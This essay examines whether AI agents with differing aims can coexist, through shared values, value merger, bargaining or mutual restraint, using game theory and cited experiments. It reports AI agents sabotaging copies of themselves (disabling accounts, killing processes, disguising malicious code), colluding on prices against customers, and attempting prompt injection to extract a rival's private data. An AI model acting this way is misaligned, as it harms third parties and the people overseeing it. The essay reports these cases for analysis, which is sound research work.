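# Do AI Systems Need Shared Values to Coexist? Value Convergence, Mutual Restraint and Pluralism

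## The question: many AI systems with different aims

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by choosing its own series of steps. It may search the web, write code, place orders or negotiate a price. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Most research on AI safety has focused on how to make a single system do what the people it serves want, which is known as the alignment problem. When many systems from different developers act for principals whose interests diverge, there is a further question of how the systems will treat each other and what will happen to the people around them.

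Some people think AI systems with different aims will be safe together only if they come to hold the same values. Others think the systems can keep different values and still coexist through restraint, bargains and common rules.

### Agents on both sides of the deal

Until recently this was mostly a question for theorists. Then, in December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a week-long market in which AI agents bought and sold on behalf of 69 of its San Francisco employees. *Project Deal* (2026) reports that Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each agent got $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in ordinary English, and no human approved prices during trading. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants later rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from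 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the scores were around 4.

The stakes in this market were low. Claude agents traded items such as a snowboard and nineteen ping-pong balls for colleagues who were spending their employer's money. Elsewhere the sums are larger. Walmart uses an automated platform to negotiate more supplier contracts than human negotiators could handle one by one, according to *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). Agents have also begun to negotiate legal contracts with one another. Several companies now offer capable agents, so an agent may well find itself negotiating with one from a different developer. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025) expect a vast economy of agents to emerge without anyone planning it, and to trade faster than people can directly oversee. They also expect few barriers between it and the human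 economy, so a crash among the agents would affect people too.

### Why loyalty to a principal does not settle it

Suppose two manufacturers need the same chip, and the supplier has one batch left. Each firm sends a purchasing agent to buy the batch as cheaply as possible. Both agents are as well aligned as their firms could want: each understands its firm's needs, reports honestly to it and has no schemes of its own. They bid against each other, the price rises, and only one firm gets the chips.

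So far this is ordinary competition, but the agents could do more than raise their bids. An agent could jump the supplier's queue by placing orders it means to cancel, or flood the ordering system so that the rival's bids never arrive. It could also try prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in a message in the hope that the rival's agent will obey it and give away private information. Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026) reports that an agent tried this in one of the more than 180,000 automated negotiations that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School staged. Or the two agents could quietly agree to keep their bids low and split the batch, which would help both firms and hurt the supplier. Any of these tactics might get a firm its chips for less, so greater loyalty to the firm gives an agent no reason to avoid them.

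Many decent firms would not want to get their chips by such means, and an agent that really understood its principal would know this. But the agent's good behaviour then depends on the principal's decency, and not every principal is decent. Even two decent firms might disagree about when hard bargaining becomes foul play.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that a system can match its specification perfectly, values included, and still make things worse once it acts among other systems that adapt to it. They imagine a Friday evening in 2027 when three rival reservation agents learn to make phantom bookings to hold tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and prices rise with the apparent demand. Hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty, even though every system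 has done its job. The scenario is invented, but Trivedi and colleagues also point to pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating.

LaCroix (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from economics. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* argues that the question "is this system aligned?" is incomplete until one adds for whom. A system may serve one group at the expense of another even if its objective is well specified and its principal can check everything it does. The chip buyers' agents are an example, since neither is aligned from the supplier's perspective.

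The technical standards for agents do not fill the gap either. Protocols exist for giving an agent access to a resource, letting it pay, and checking its identity and record. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that there is no protocol yet for deciding which agent gets a resource when many compete for it. Developers have noticed the omission. Colliander, citing a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources, writes that Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while still respecting a reasonable outcome, and is weighing how suspicious an agent should be of other agents without becoming paranoid. Anthropic declined to comment.

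### Values, goals, rules and conduct

Much of the disagreement about coexistence is about what the agents would have to share, so it helps to distinguish values, goals, rules and conduct. An agent's values are the things it treats as worth bringing about or respecting for their own sake. A goal is a particular result it is currently working towards, often one assigned by its principal. A rule requires or forbids some kind of action, and an agent may follow a rule without valuing what the rule protects. Conduct is what the agent does. For example, a purchasing agent might value honesty, have the goal of securing a batch of chips, and follow a rule against contacting rival bidders. Its conduct might consist of sending three bids and an email.

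Some philosophers object to saying that AI systems have values. LaCroix holds that artificial agents have no inherent values, only objective functions that somebody programmed. The question of coexistence still arises if a system consistently favours some outcomes across many tasks, and not only as a means to others.

Agents with the same values can still have clashing goals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told three copies of one model to each rewrite the same piece of server software in a different programming language. Training had given all three the same values. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. With every model Anthropic tried, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts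 that repeatedly killed rival processes, and passed off malicious code as another agent's work.

The outcome depended on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, though in some of these one agent had first won by force and then undone its victory. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or were never settled. These results could suggest that shared values do not prevent conflict, since identical copies fought, or that the right values end it, since the newer model mostly made peace. The experiment can't show which reading is correct, because the truces may have come from Mythos 5's values or from a better guess at what the other agents were doing. Anthropic suspects that foresight about how others will react explains at least part of the result.

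### Three answers

*Value convergence* means that different agents come to hold the same values. Their developers might design them that way, or the agents might get there by reflection or agreement. If convergence were complete, the two purchasing agents would both care about, say, the welfare of everyone the chips affect, and would work out together which firm needed the batch more.

*Value merger* is an agreement by which agents with different values commit to pursue one combined goal. The purchasing agents might bind themselves to maximise a weighted sum of the two firms' profits, and then act like the buyer for a single joint company. Merger differs from convergence, though an observer could easily confuse the two, because each agent would still rank outcomes in its own way if the agreement lapsed.

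Under *mutual restraint*, which is less demanding, each agent forgoes some actions that would serve its own goals, on the understanding that the others will do the same. The purchasing agents still compete for the chips, but neither places phantom orders or attacks the other's systems. When this produces lasting peace and cooperation among agents whose values still differ, the result is *pluralistic coexistence*. People drawn to this answer tend to ask "How can we live together?" before they ask what everyone ought to value. Trivedi and colleagues would similarly replace the question of what humans want with the question of which arrangements last when all parties, human and artificial, keep adapting to each other.

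Convergence needs a process that makes values the same, and some reason to think those values are good. A merger needs weights that all sides accept, and a commitment that holds after one side comes to regret it. Restraint needs a list of things not to do and, harder to supply, a motive for agents to keep to the list when breaking it would benefit them.

### Payoffs, dilemmas and equilibria

A little game theory is enough to state that last difficulty exactly. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for one party, as that party judges it. Suppose that each purchasing agent cares only about its own firm and has two options. It can order what the firm needs (cooperate), or it can try to move up the queue by padding the order with units it plans to cancel (defect). In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

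| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both firms order honestly, the supplier can plan and each firm gets 2. If only one pads its order, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If both pad, neither firm moves ahead in the queue, the supplier can't plan properly, and each firm gets 1.

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and game theorists say that defection *dominates*. B faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

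This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a *social dilemma*, in which each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Mutual defection is an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. An agent that switched to cooperating by itself would see its payoff drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either agent could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. More intelligence does not help, because two agents that understand the table perfectly can still both defect.

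The three answers address the payoffs in this table in different ways. To model shared values, suppose that A gives B's gain a weight *w* relative to its own, where 0 is indifference and 1 is equal concern. If B cooperates, A values cooperation at 2 + 2*w* and defection at 3. If B defects, A values cooperation at 3*w* and defection at 1 + *w*. In both cases, A prefers cooperation once *w* is more than one half. With these payoffs, the agents can therefore escape the dilemma without sharing values completely, as long as they care about each other's principals more than half as much as their own. Under merger, the agents maximize their total payoff, which is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. Each agent could still gain by defecting under the original payoffs, so the commitment has to bind. Restraint leaves the agents' values unchanged and tries to prevent or penalize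 defection. It is hard to see what would do that in a single anonymous encounter, though repeated dealings and enforceable contracts change the incentives.

Agents can also fail to get along when neither is tempted to cheat. Suppose the two agents have to exchange delivery data and can use either a good format or a clumsy one. Each gets 2 if both pick the good format, 1 if both pick the clumsy one, and 0 if they pick differently. This is a *coordination game*. It has two equilibria, and a pair that has settled on the clumsy format will stay there, because an agent that switches alone gets nothing. If the formats were equally good, even agents with exactly the same values would need some signal or convention to settle on the same one.

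Trivedi and colleagues think the main danger lies in coordination problems. Most of these have several stable outcomes, or equilibria, some much worse than others, and a society of fast-adapting systems may fall into a bad one and be unable to get out. They define cooperation as the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids harmful ones. This definition is broader than the one in the table, where cooperating just means making a certain move.

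### Three standards of success

People often use different standards when they say that AI systems could or could not "coexist", and an arrangement can meet one standard while failing another.

The least demanding standard is the absence of violent conflict. For software agents, violence means attacks such as the account lockouts and process-killing scripts in the server experiment, and any physical harm they might cause. Two firms whose agents both pad their orders meet this standard. Agents that have given up also meet it, as in some of the server runs, where all the agents but one stopped trying and the fighting ended without cooperation.

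A stricter standard is efficient cooperation. Economists usually call an outcome efficient if no available alternative would make one party better off and nobody worse off. Mutual defection fails this test because both agents would get 2 instead of 1 if they cooperated. Mutual cooperation passes, but so does the outcome in which one agent exploits the other and gets 3 while its victim gets 0, since any change would leave the exploiter worse off. Judging outcomes by their total payoff would favour mutual cooperation, but an outcome with a high total can still leave one agent badly off.

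Protecting the weakest party, humans included, means judging each outcome by the payoff of whoever does worst. That payoff is 2 when both parties cooperate, 1 when both defect and 0 when one exploits the other, so by this measure wasteful mutual defection is better than efficient exploitation.

People represented by a weaker AI agent can get worse deals without noticing. Anthropic secretly varied which model represented people in its office market. For the same item, Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, when the median price was $12. People with the weaker model rated their deals as no less fair. The sample was small and the volunteers were all colleagues, but other studies also found that stronger models get better deals. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that in simulated retail bargaining,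 buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they would have in an even match. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a book-trading sequel to the office market, the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did. By Colliander's account, telling an agent to be ruthless gained it 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while moving from the company's cheapest model to the more powerful Opus gained six times as much.

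The weakest party may be someone outside the agents' interaction. Anthropic also placed between three and eight agents in a simulated market as competing sellers, with the same wholesale costs and the aim of maximising their own profits. Given a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Anthropic reports that when the researchers removed every direct means of communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through the public listings. The sellers coexisted peacefully and, from their own point of view, cooperated very well, but in a real market their customers would have paid higher prices as a result.

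## What it would mean for AI systems to share values

Suppose the two chip buyers run on copies of one model, which rival firms A and B have licensed from its developer. The agents differ only in a page of instructions that names their employer. "Sharing values" has at least four meanings, and the two agents do not share values in all of them.

### Four meanings of "shared values"

On the most demanding reading, agents share values only if they have the same utility function over states of the world. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, and an agent with one picks the action with the highest expected number. If both copies score outcomes by the welfare of everyone the chips affect, they score every outcome the same. Neither cares which firm employs it, so they have no conflict of interest.

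Agents can also share a role but want different outcomes. Training gives both copies the aim "serve my principal", and a comparison of the two models would show no difference. But "my principal" means firm A for one copy and firm B for the other, so one ranks outcomes by A's profit and the other by B's. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant gives the example of King Francis I, who supposedly pledged to want whatever his brother Charles wanted, when both monarchs wanted Milan. Agents in this position still face the payoffs of the padded-order dilemma.

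Being copies might change how they reason about those payoffs. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems, explains that some decision theorists think one should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against a sufficiently similar opponent, because this makes the opponent more likely to cooperate too. Douglas Hofstadter called this idea superrationality. Two copies that expect to choose alike would compare payoffs of 2 each with 1 each and order honestly. This relies on similar reasoning, so agents with opposed values could also cooperate this way, and copies might not if their instructions led them to think differently.

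A third possibility is a common minimum. The political philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Thick and Thin* (1994), distinguishes the "thick" morality of a particular society, with its history and detail, from a "thin" morality that people in very different societies recognise. Walzer recalls watching marchers in Prague in 1989 whose signs said "Truth" and "Justice". Foreigners understood at once and could take their side, even if they disagreed with the marchers about schools or taxes. The two buyers could share only a thin morality if A's instructions stressed loyalty to old suppliers and B's put price first, but both agents rejected fraud and sabotage. Phantom orders and prompt injection would stop, but the bidding war would go on. The agents might also interpret the minimum differently. Both could condemn lying but disagree about whether it is a lie to overstate the price at which one would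 walk away.

Finally, the agents may agree only on a procedure, such as a sealed-bid auction or drawing lots. They then don't need to agree on who ought to have the chips, but the loser has to accept the result. Their interests still conflict, partly over which procedure to use, since an auction favors the richer firm and a queue favors the faster agent.

The claim that AI systems must share values to be safe together is most plausible if sharing values means having the same utility function. A developer that sells one model to many customers has given the copies something closer to a common job description, perhaps with a minimum set of shared values. The fights in Anthropic's server experiment are weak evidence about agents with the same utility function, because each copy had its own assignment to finish.

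### How agents with the same utility function can still fail

Suppose the chips would do equal good at either firm. If both agents order, the supplier's system rejects both orders, and if neither does, it scraps the batch. Both agents score the outcome 1 if exactly one orders and 0 otherwise. There are two equally good equilibria, one where only A's agent orders and one where only B's does.

If the copies reason identically and can't communicate, they will both order or both hold back, and score 0. They can do better by randomising, but if each orders with probability *p*, the chance that exactly one orders is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. So two agents that agree completely about values lose the chips at least half the time, even though a simple rule such as "the firm that comes first in the alphabet orders" would have saved the chips every time. Their similarity hurts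 them here, because two different agents might have broken the tie by accident.

Differences in belief cause another kind of failure. Perhaps A's agent has read that its firm supplies a dialysis clinic, while B's agent knows of a hospital that depends on B. Both agents care equally about all the patients, but each concludes that its own firm should get the batch. LaCroix similarly points out that an agent may do what its principal doesn't want, even if their incentives are identical, because the two have different information.

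The copies could pool what they know, and they have less reason to lie to each other than rivals with opposed aims do. But if A's agent is convinced that B's agent has misread the evidence, it might still see deception as the best way to help the patients.

### Making one utility function out of two

Agents with different utility functions could try to get the benefits of a common one by merging under a combined goal. The best-known account of what that goal should look like comes from the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi was trying to put utilitarian ethics on a firmer footing, but the mathematics applies to any group.

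Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives an exact statement of the theorem. Take a fixed group of individuals, a finite set of outcomes, and all the lotteries over them, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. Assume three things:

1. Each individual's ranking of the lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, so it matches the ranking by expected value of some utility function.
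2. The overall ranking obeys the same axioms.
3. If every individual ranks one lottery at least as high as another, so does the overall ranking, and if some individual also ranks it strictly higher, so does the overall ranking.

It follows that the overall ranking is a ranking by the expected sum of the individuals' utilities, provided each utility function is given the right scale. These functions have no natural unit. Multiplying all of one individual's utilities by ten leaves that individual's choices the same, but it also multiplies their influence on the sum by ten. Harsanyi's theorem therefore implies that the two firms' agents should maximise a weighted sum, but it does not determine the weights.

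A graph shows why weighted sums come up. Each point is a policy the merged agent could follow, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. Because the agent can also choose between policies at random, the points fill a region with no dents. At any point on the outer edge, a straight line can touch the region without cutting into it, and the line's slope gives the weights for which that point is best. A policy that maximises no weighted sum lies inside the edge, so both parties could do better under another policy.

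Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves a version of this for a machine that makes a series of decisions for two owners. Critch also points out that the efficient policies include serving the first owner and ignoring the second. It is hard to imagine two nations agreeing to that.

### Choosing the weights by bargaining

So the parties have to bargain over which point on the edge to choose. Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, turned this into a mathematical problem in 1950. The inputs are the set of utility pairs that the parties could reach by agreement and a fallback point, which is what each gets if they fail to agree. If A's fallback is *d*<sub>A</sub> and B's is *d*<sub>B</sub>, Nash's solution is the feasible pair (*x*<sub>A</sub>, *x*<sub>B</sub>) that maximises

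(*x*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>) × (*x*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>),

where neither party gets less than its fallback. Suppose the two firms can earn 10 between them by buying jointly. If both would get nothing without a deal, the product is largest when they take 5 each. If A has another supplier and would earn 2 anyway, the product becomes (*x*<sub>A</sub> − 2) × (10 − *x*<sub>A</sub>), which is largest when A takes 6 and B takes 4.

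The reason to multiply the gains is that only this solution satisfies all the conditions Nash listed for a reasonable one. It has to be efficient, treat parties in identical positions alike, not depend on the units of utility, and stay the same if options nobody chose are removed. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that replacing the efficiency condition with a requirement that nobody ends up below the fallback gives the same solution. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, also derived a solution from a model of the negotiation itself.

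The parties never have to compare their utilities, because the units don't matter. If B counts its profit in cents, the product is a hundred times larger, but its maximum stays in the same place. The maximum of Harsanyi's sum could move unless someone adjusted the weights.

A merged agent may not carry out the bargain the firms struck. If they agree on 5 each and build an agent to maximise their total profit, it will be indifferent between giving them 5 each and giving A all 10, since both add up to 10. Critch lists this among the approach's unsolved problems and suggests adjusting the utility functions slightly so that the edge of the region is curved and the weights determine a single point.

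### The values handshake

In a July 2008 message to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, Wei Dai suggested that AIs might voluntarily merge in this way. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for haggling and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because neither knows everything the other knows. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but have more trouble getting managers and staff to serve the combined company.

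AIs might avoid both problems by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, checking it during construction, and handing over everything they own to it. Dai thought checking a new AI as it was built would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running, and concluded that a society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

The term "values handshake" came later, from Scott Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an April Fools' Day essay that was at least partly a joke. In it, an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips meets one that wants thumbtacks. Both calculate that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they rewrite themselves as a single AI that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. This handshake avoids the war, and it has an advantage over dividing up the universe because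 each resource can go to whichever product it suits better.

Dai soon found cases where rational AIs would refuse. In one example from Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, a paperclip AI gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips and nothing otherwise, and a staple AI has the same kind of goal for staples. They can't both succeed. A merged AI that maximised the sum would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to work, so the AI with the less likely goal would never agree to merge. Both might accept a coin toss, but an expected utility maximiser never prefers a coin toss between two goals to simply pursuing the better one.​​

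The two AIs could avoid this by tossing the coin before they merge and using the result to choose the merged AI's goal. Critch's mathematics allows this kind of random choice at the start.

It is less clear how a handshake would work between today's systems. Nobody can extract a utility function from a language model and average it with another model's. Two models could instead negotiate a successor with compromise values, but each would have to verify the successor's values, and current methods can't do that reliably for neural networks. Each would also have to trust that the other had not hidden a backup copy of itself.

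If AIs learn to merge, people might lose some protection. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai discusses Robin Hanson's suggestion that humans could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Merged AIs would not need laws among themselves. Dai also argues that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it could not merge with one that doesn't, so this safety feature might put it at a disadvantage.

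### When the parties believe different things

Averaging two agents' beliefs along with their utilities can prevent a merger. In another of Dai's examples, two AIs find a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 units to each of them, and trying a combination subtracts 2 units. Each is 90% sure of a different combination, so each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from its own guess and wants to try it. The two AIs would refuse to merge because they know that a merged AI with averaged beliefs would give each guess a probability of 45%, expect only 1.35, and leave the safe shut.

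Critch works out what the merged agent should do instead. Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them tomorrow. Alice thinks the probability of rain is 0.9, and Bob thinks it is 0.1. With an even split, each gets half a cake. But if the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it rains and Bob the whole cake when it doesn't, each expects 0.9 of a cake. Both prefer this bet on the weather to the even split.

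A robot with fixed weights has no reason to carry out the bet. If it gives more weight to Alice's share or to Bob's, that person gets the cake whatever the weather. If it weights their shares equally, every division is equally good, so it would carry out the bet only by chance.

In Critch's own version, which uses the colour of the cake instead of the weather, even this tie disappears. Half a cake is worth 20 to each person and a whole one 30, so the bet is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 to each, compared with 20 for an even split. But no fixed weights lead to the bet, because the robot always splits the cake if Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, always gives her all of it above that range, and always gives Bob all of it below.

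What does work is for the robot to maximise

*w*<sub>A</sub> × P<sub>A</sub>(what it has observed) × E<sub>A</sub>[*U*<sub>A</sub>] + *w*<sub>B</sub> × P<sub>B</sub>(what it has observed) × E<sub>B</sub>[*U*<sub>B</sub>].

Here the *w*s are the starting weights, each P is the probability one person gave to the robot's observations, and each E is the utility that person would now expect from an action. So the robot judges each person's interests by that person's own beliefs, and it gives more weight to whoever predicted better. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and it rains, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1, and Alice gets the cake. If they had held the same beliefs, the ratio would never change, and the rule would reduce to Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) suggests that the result matters for treaties and joint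 ventures as well as robots.

Greaves mentions an objection to such bets by the economists Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who hold that we should defer to people's tastes but not to their beliefs about facts. An observer who thought the chance of rain was 0.5 would value the bet at 15 for each person, less than the 20 they would get by sharing. The effect on each person's weight also builds up over time. If Alice put the chance of rain at 0.9 and Bob put it at 0.1 on each of three days, and it rained every day, her weight would be 729 times his. Bob's poor weather predictions would leave him with almost no say in anything the robot did.

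Critch accepts that this is a little counterintuitive, but shows that any other rule produces a deal that both parties could improve on, as each judges it. The proof assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice instead has information that Bob lacks, Bob might do better to bargain for that information before they set the weights.

### Threats and the fallback point

A merger therefore needs a commitment that each side can verify, and utilities that the parties can either compare or bargain over. It also needs a fallback point, which the parties have an incentive to manipulate before bargaining starts. Critch notes that a party might exaggerate how well it would do without a deal. It could also threaten to make the other side's fallback worse.

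In the earlier example, two firms can earn 10 together and nothing apart, so they take 5 each. Suppose firm A credibly threatens to attack firm B's ordering system if the talks fail, which would cost B 4 and A 1. The fallback point is now (−1, −4), and Nash's solution gives A 6.5 and B 3.5, so A gains 1.5 without carrying out the attack. Alexander's handshake has the same flaw, since an AI that builds up its weapons before the meeting gets a larger share of the merged goal.

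*Safe Pareto improvements* are a partial reply. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) defines them as changes to the parties' strategies that leave everyone at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. For example, two parties on the brink of war over some territory could tell their delegates to accept a lottery instead, with each side's chance of getting the territory equal to its chance of winning the war. This avoids the fighting without either side giving up bargaining power.

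A *surrogate goal* applies this idea to threats. In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob's business leaves the local market. Bob can tell his AI agent to care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping the advertising. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way, and Bob is unharmed if she carries out the threat. This works only if Alice believes that the agent cares equally about both. Because she might still stick with the original threat, Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to it.

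Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models such a goal, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money. Explaining the goal in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, as did a three-step method in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary one, and responds to the translation without seeing the original. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. So the behaviour is feasible, at least when the agent only has to choose whether to give in. But even a perfect surrogate goal makes threats less harmful without making them less profitable, so it doesn't fully answer the objection.

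Safe Pareto improvements are more useful when the parties disagree about what would happen without a deal. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each chooses to dare or swerve. If each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will accept a coin toss over who gives way. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this problem with a substitute game they call a token game. The players write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, having already committed to real actions and payments that depend on what they write.

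| | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same strategic choice as before and should play the same way. Whatever they do, neither is worse off than under the old payoffs. The improvement is possible because the second player has an extra move, conceding, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player wouldn't choose to concede on their own, but the players can agree to it and share the 8, while the ordinary outcomes total at most 6. If both write "dare", however, they carry out a lottery that still has a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash.

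Such improvements don't always exist. If a game's likely outcomes are already efficient, there may be no further gain to share. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that payments between the players make improvements considerably more common in randomly generated games, and that outside bettors make them possible in almost any game where one side's gain isn't exactly the other's loss.

The players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. DiGiovanni and colleagues study this with two AI assistants arranging a meeting. The first assistant's principal values slot 1 at 3 and slot 2 at 1, the second's principal values them the other way round, and both principals value slot 3 at 1. If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite, no meeting happens and both get 0. The assistants could instead run programs that read each other's code and, if their demands conflict, switch to any improvement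 that both programs specify.

Under mild assumptions, including that nobody punishes a program for being willing to renegotiate, each player does at least as well, by its own judgment, if it is willing to renegotiate up to a certain point. At that point, each player gets the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome, which is 1 here, as in slot 3. A coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would give each player an expected payoff of 2, but DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players with conflicting interests can still fail to do better than the guaranteed minimum, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

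## Whether values converge on their own

Bargaining over a merged goal only makes sense between agents that want different things. If advanced AI systems came to agree about ethics simply by thinking hard enough, their developers wouldn't need to arrange mergers or train the same values into every model. The hope that this will happen rests on a short argument:

1. Ideal reasoners with enough time and information would agree about ethics.
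2. AI systems get closer to ideal reasoning as they become more capable.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will agree about ethics.

For convergence to lead to peaceful coexistence, the systems must also act on what they come to believe. Two purchasing agents could agree that it is wrong to flood a rival's ordering system and still do it, just as people sometimes do things they know are wrong.

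### The case for convergence

Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes about them, and this gives them a reason to expect agreement. Astronomers with very different upbringings agree about the moons of Jupiter because the moons exist and can be observed. Similarly, if there are moral facts and reasoning can find them, careful reasoners who start with very different values should come to agree.

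Even what someone wants might be open to rational criticism. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, although the man makes no mistake about the facts. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit hoped that people would come to hold similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same moral concepts, had thought through the arguments and were free of distorting influences.

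People who aren't moral realists can also be optimistic about convergence, because many moral disputes are partly about facts. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), give the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other disputes may come from reasoning mistakes that both sides would recognise if someone pointed them out. Advanced AI should be good at resolving both kinds of dispute, so people and AI systems that start from shared principles would disagree less.

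### What coherent extrapolated volition claims

The best-known version of the idea in AI safety is about humans. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what developers should build a very powerful AI to do. The essay starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box B goes against his decision but respects his *volition*, meaning what he would choose if he knew better.

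Yudkowsky extends this to everyone. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and "had grown up farther together". The AI would model people's minds in enough detail to estimate that wish, and act on it "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". Coherence isn't a majority vote, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

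So the proposal does not assume that people would agree about everything. Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely that there is a grand unifying theory" of ethics, and wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely if humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate. An early version of the plan required less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. Yudkowsky drops this rule from the AI's starting design later in the same essay, but the idea is useful for coexistence, since agents with different values may find it easier to agree on what nobody should do.

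The essay gives no reason to think that AIs would converge on shared values by themselves. The extrapolation depends on human psychology, including human arguments and emotions. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. If any sufficiently intelligent AI arrived at good values unaided, there would be little point in building one to look for humanity's values.

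The proposal offers rival developers convergence by design. If two companies each built an AI to carry out humanity's volition, both AIs would have the same target. Yudkowsky didn't know whether projects this careful would have anything left to fight over, but he thought they could at least agree that they didn't know and see no reason to fight in the meantime. He acknowledged, however, that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different results, each satisfactory by its own standards, so the two AIs could still conflict.

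### Intelligence and final goals

Many AI safety researchers doubt that intelligence brings good values with it, and they usually state this doubt as the *orthogonality thesis*. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines this as the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligent machine might therefore have only one final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

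The thesis is easy to defend if David Hume was right that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. On that view, an AI could believe every moral truth and have no desire to act on any of them. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral motives. It might also become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it to act morally, or be so alien that nothing inside it works like a human belief or desire.

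A realist can reply that moral truths motivate anyone who fully understands them, and that no agent could become very intelligent without understanding them. If both claims are true, many combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible. Bostrom answers that skill at planning may be separate from whatever ability moral understanding requires. Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays could still be a brilliant planner. It is hard to say whether the two abilities are separate at the highest levels of intelligence, since nobody has examined a mind of that kind.

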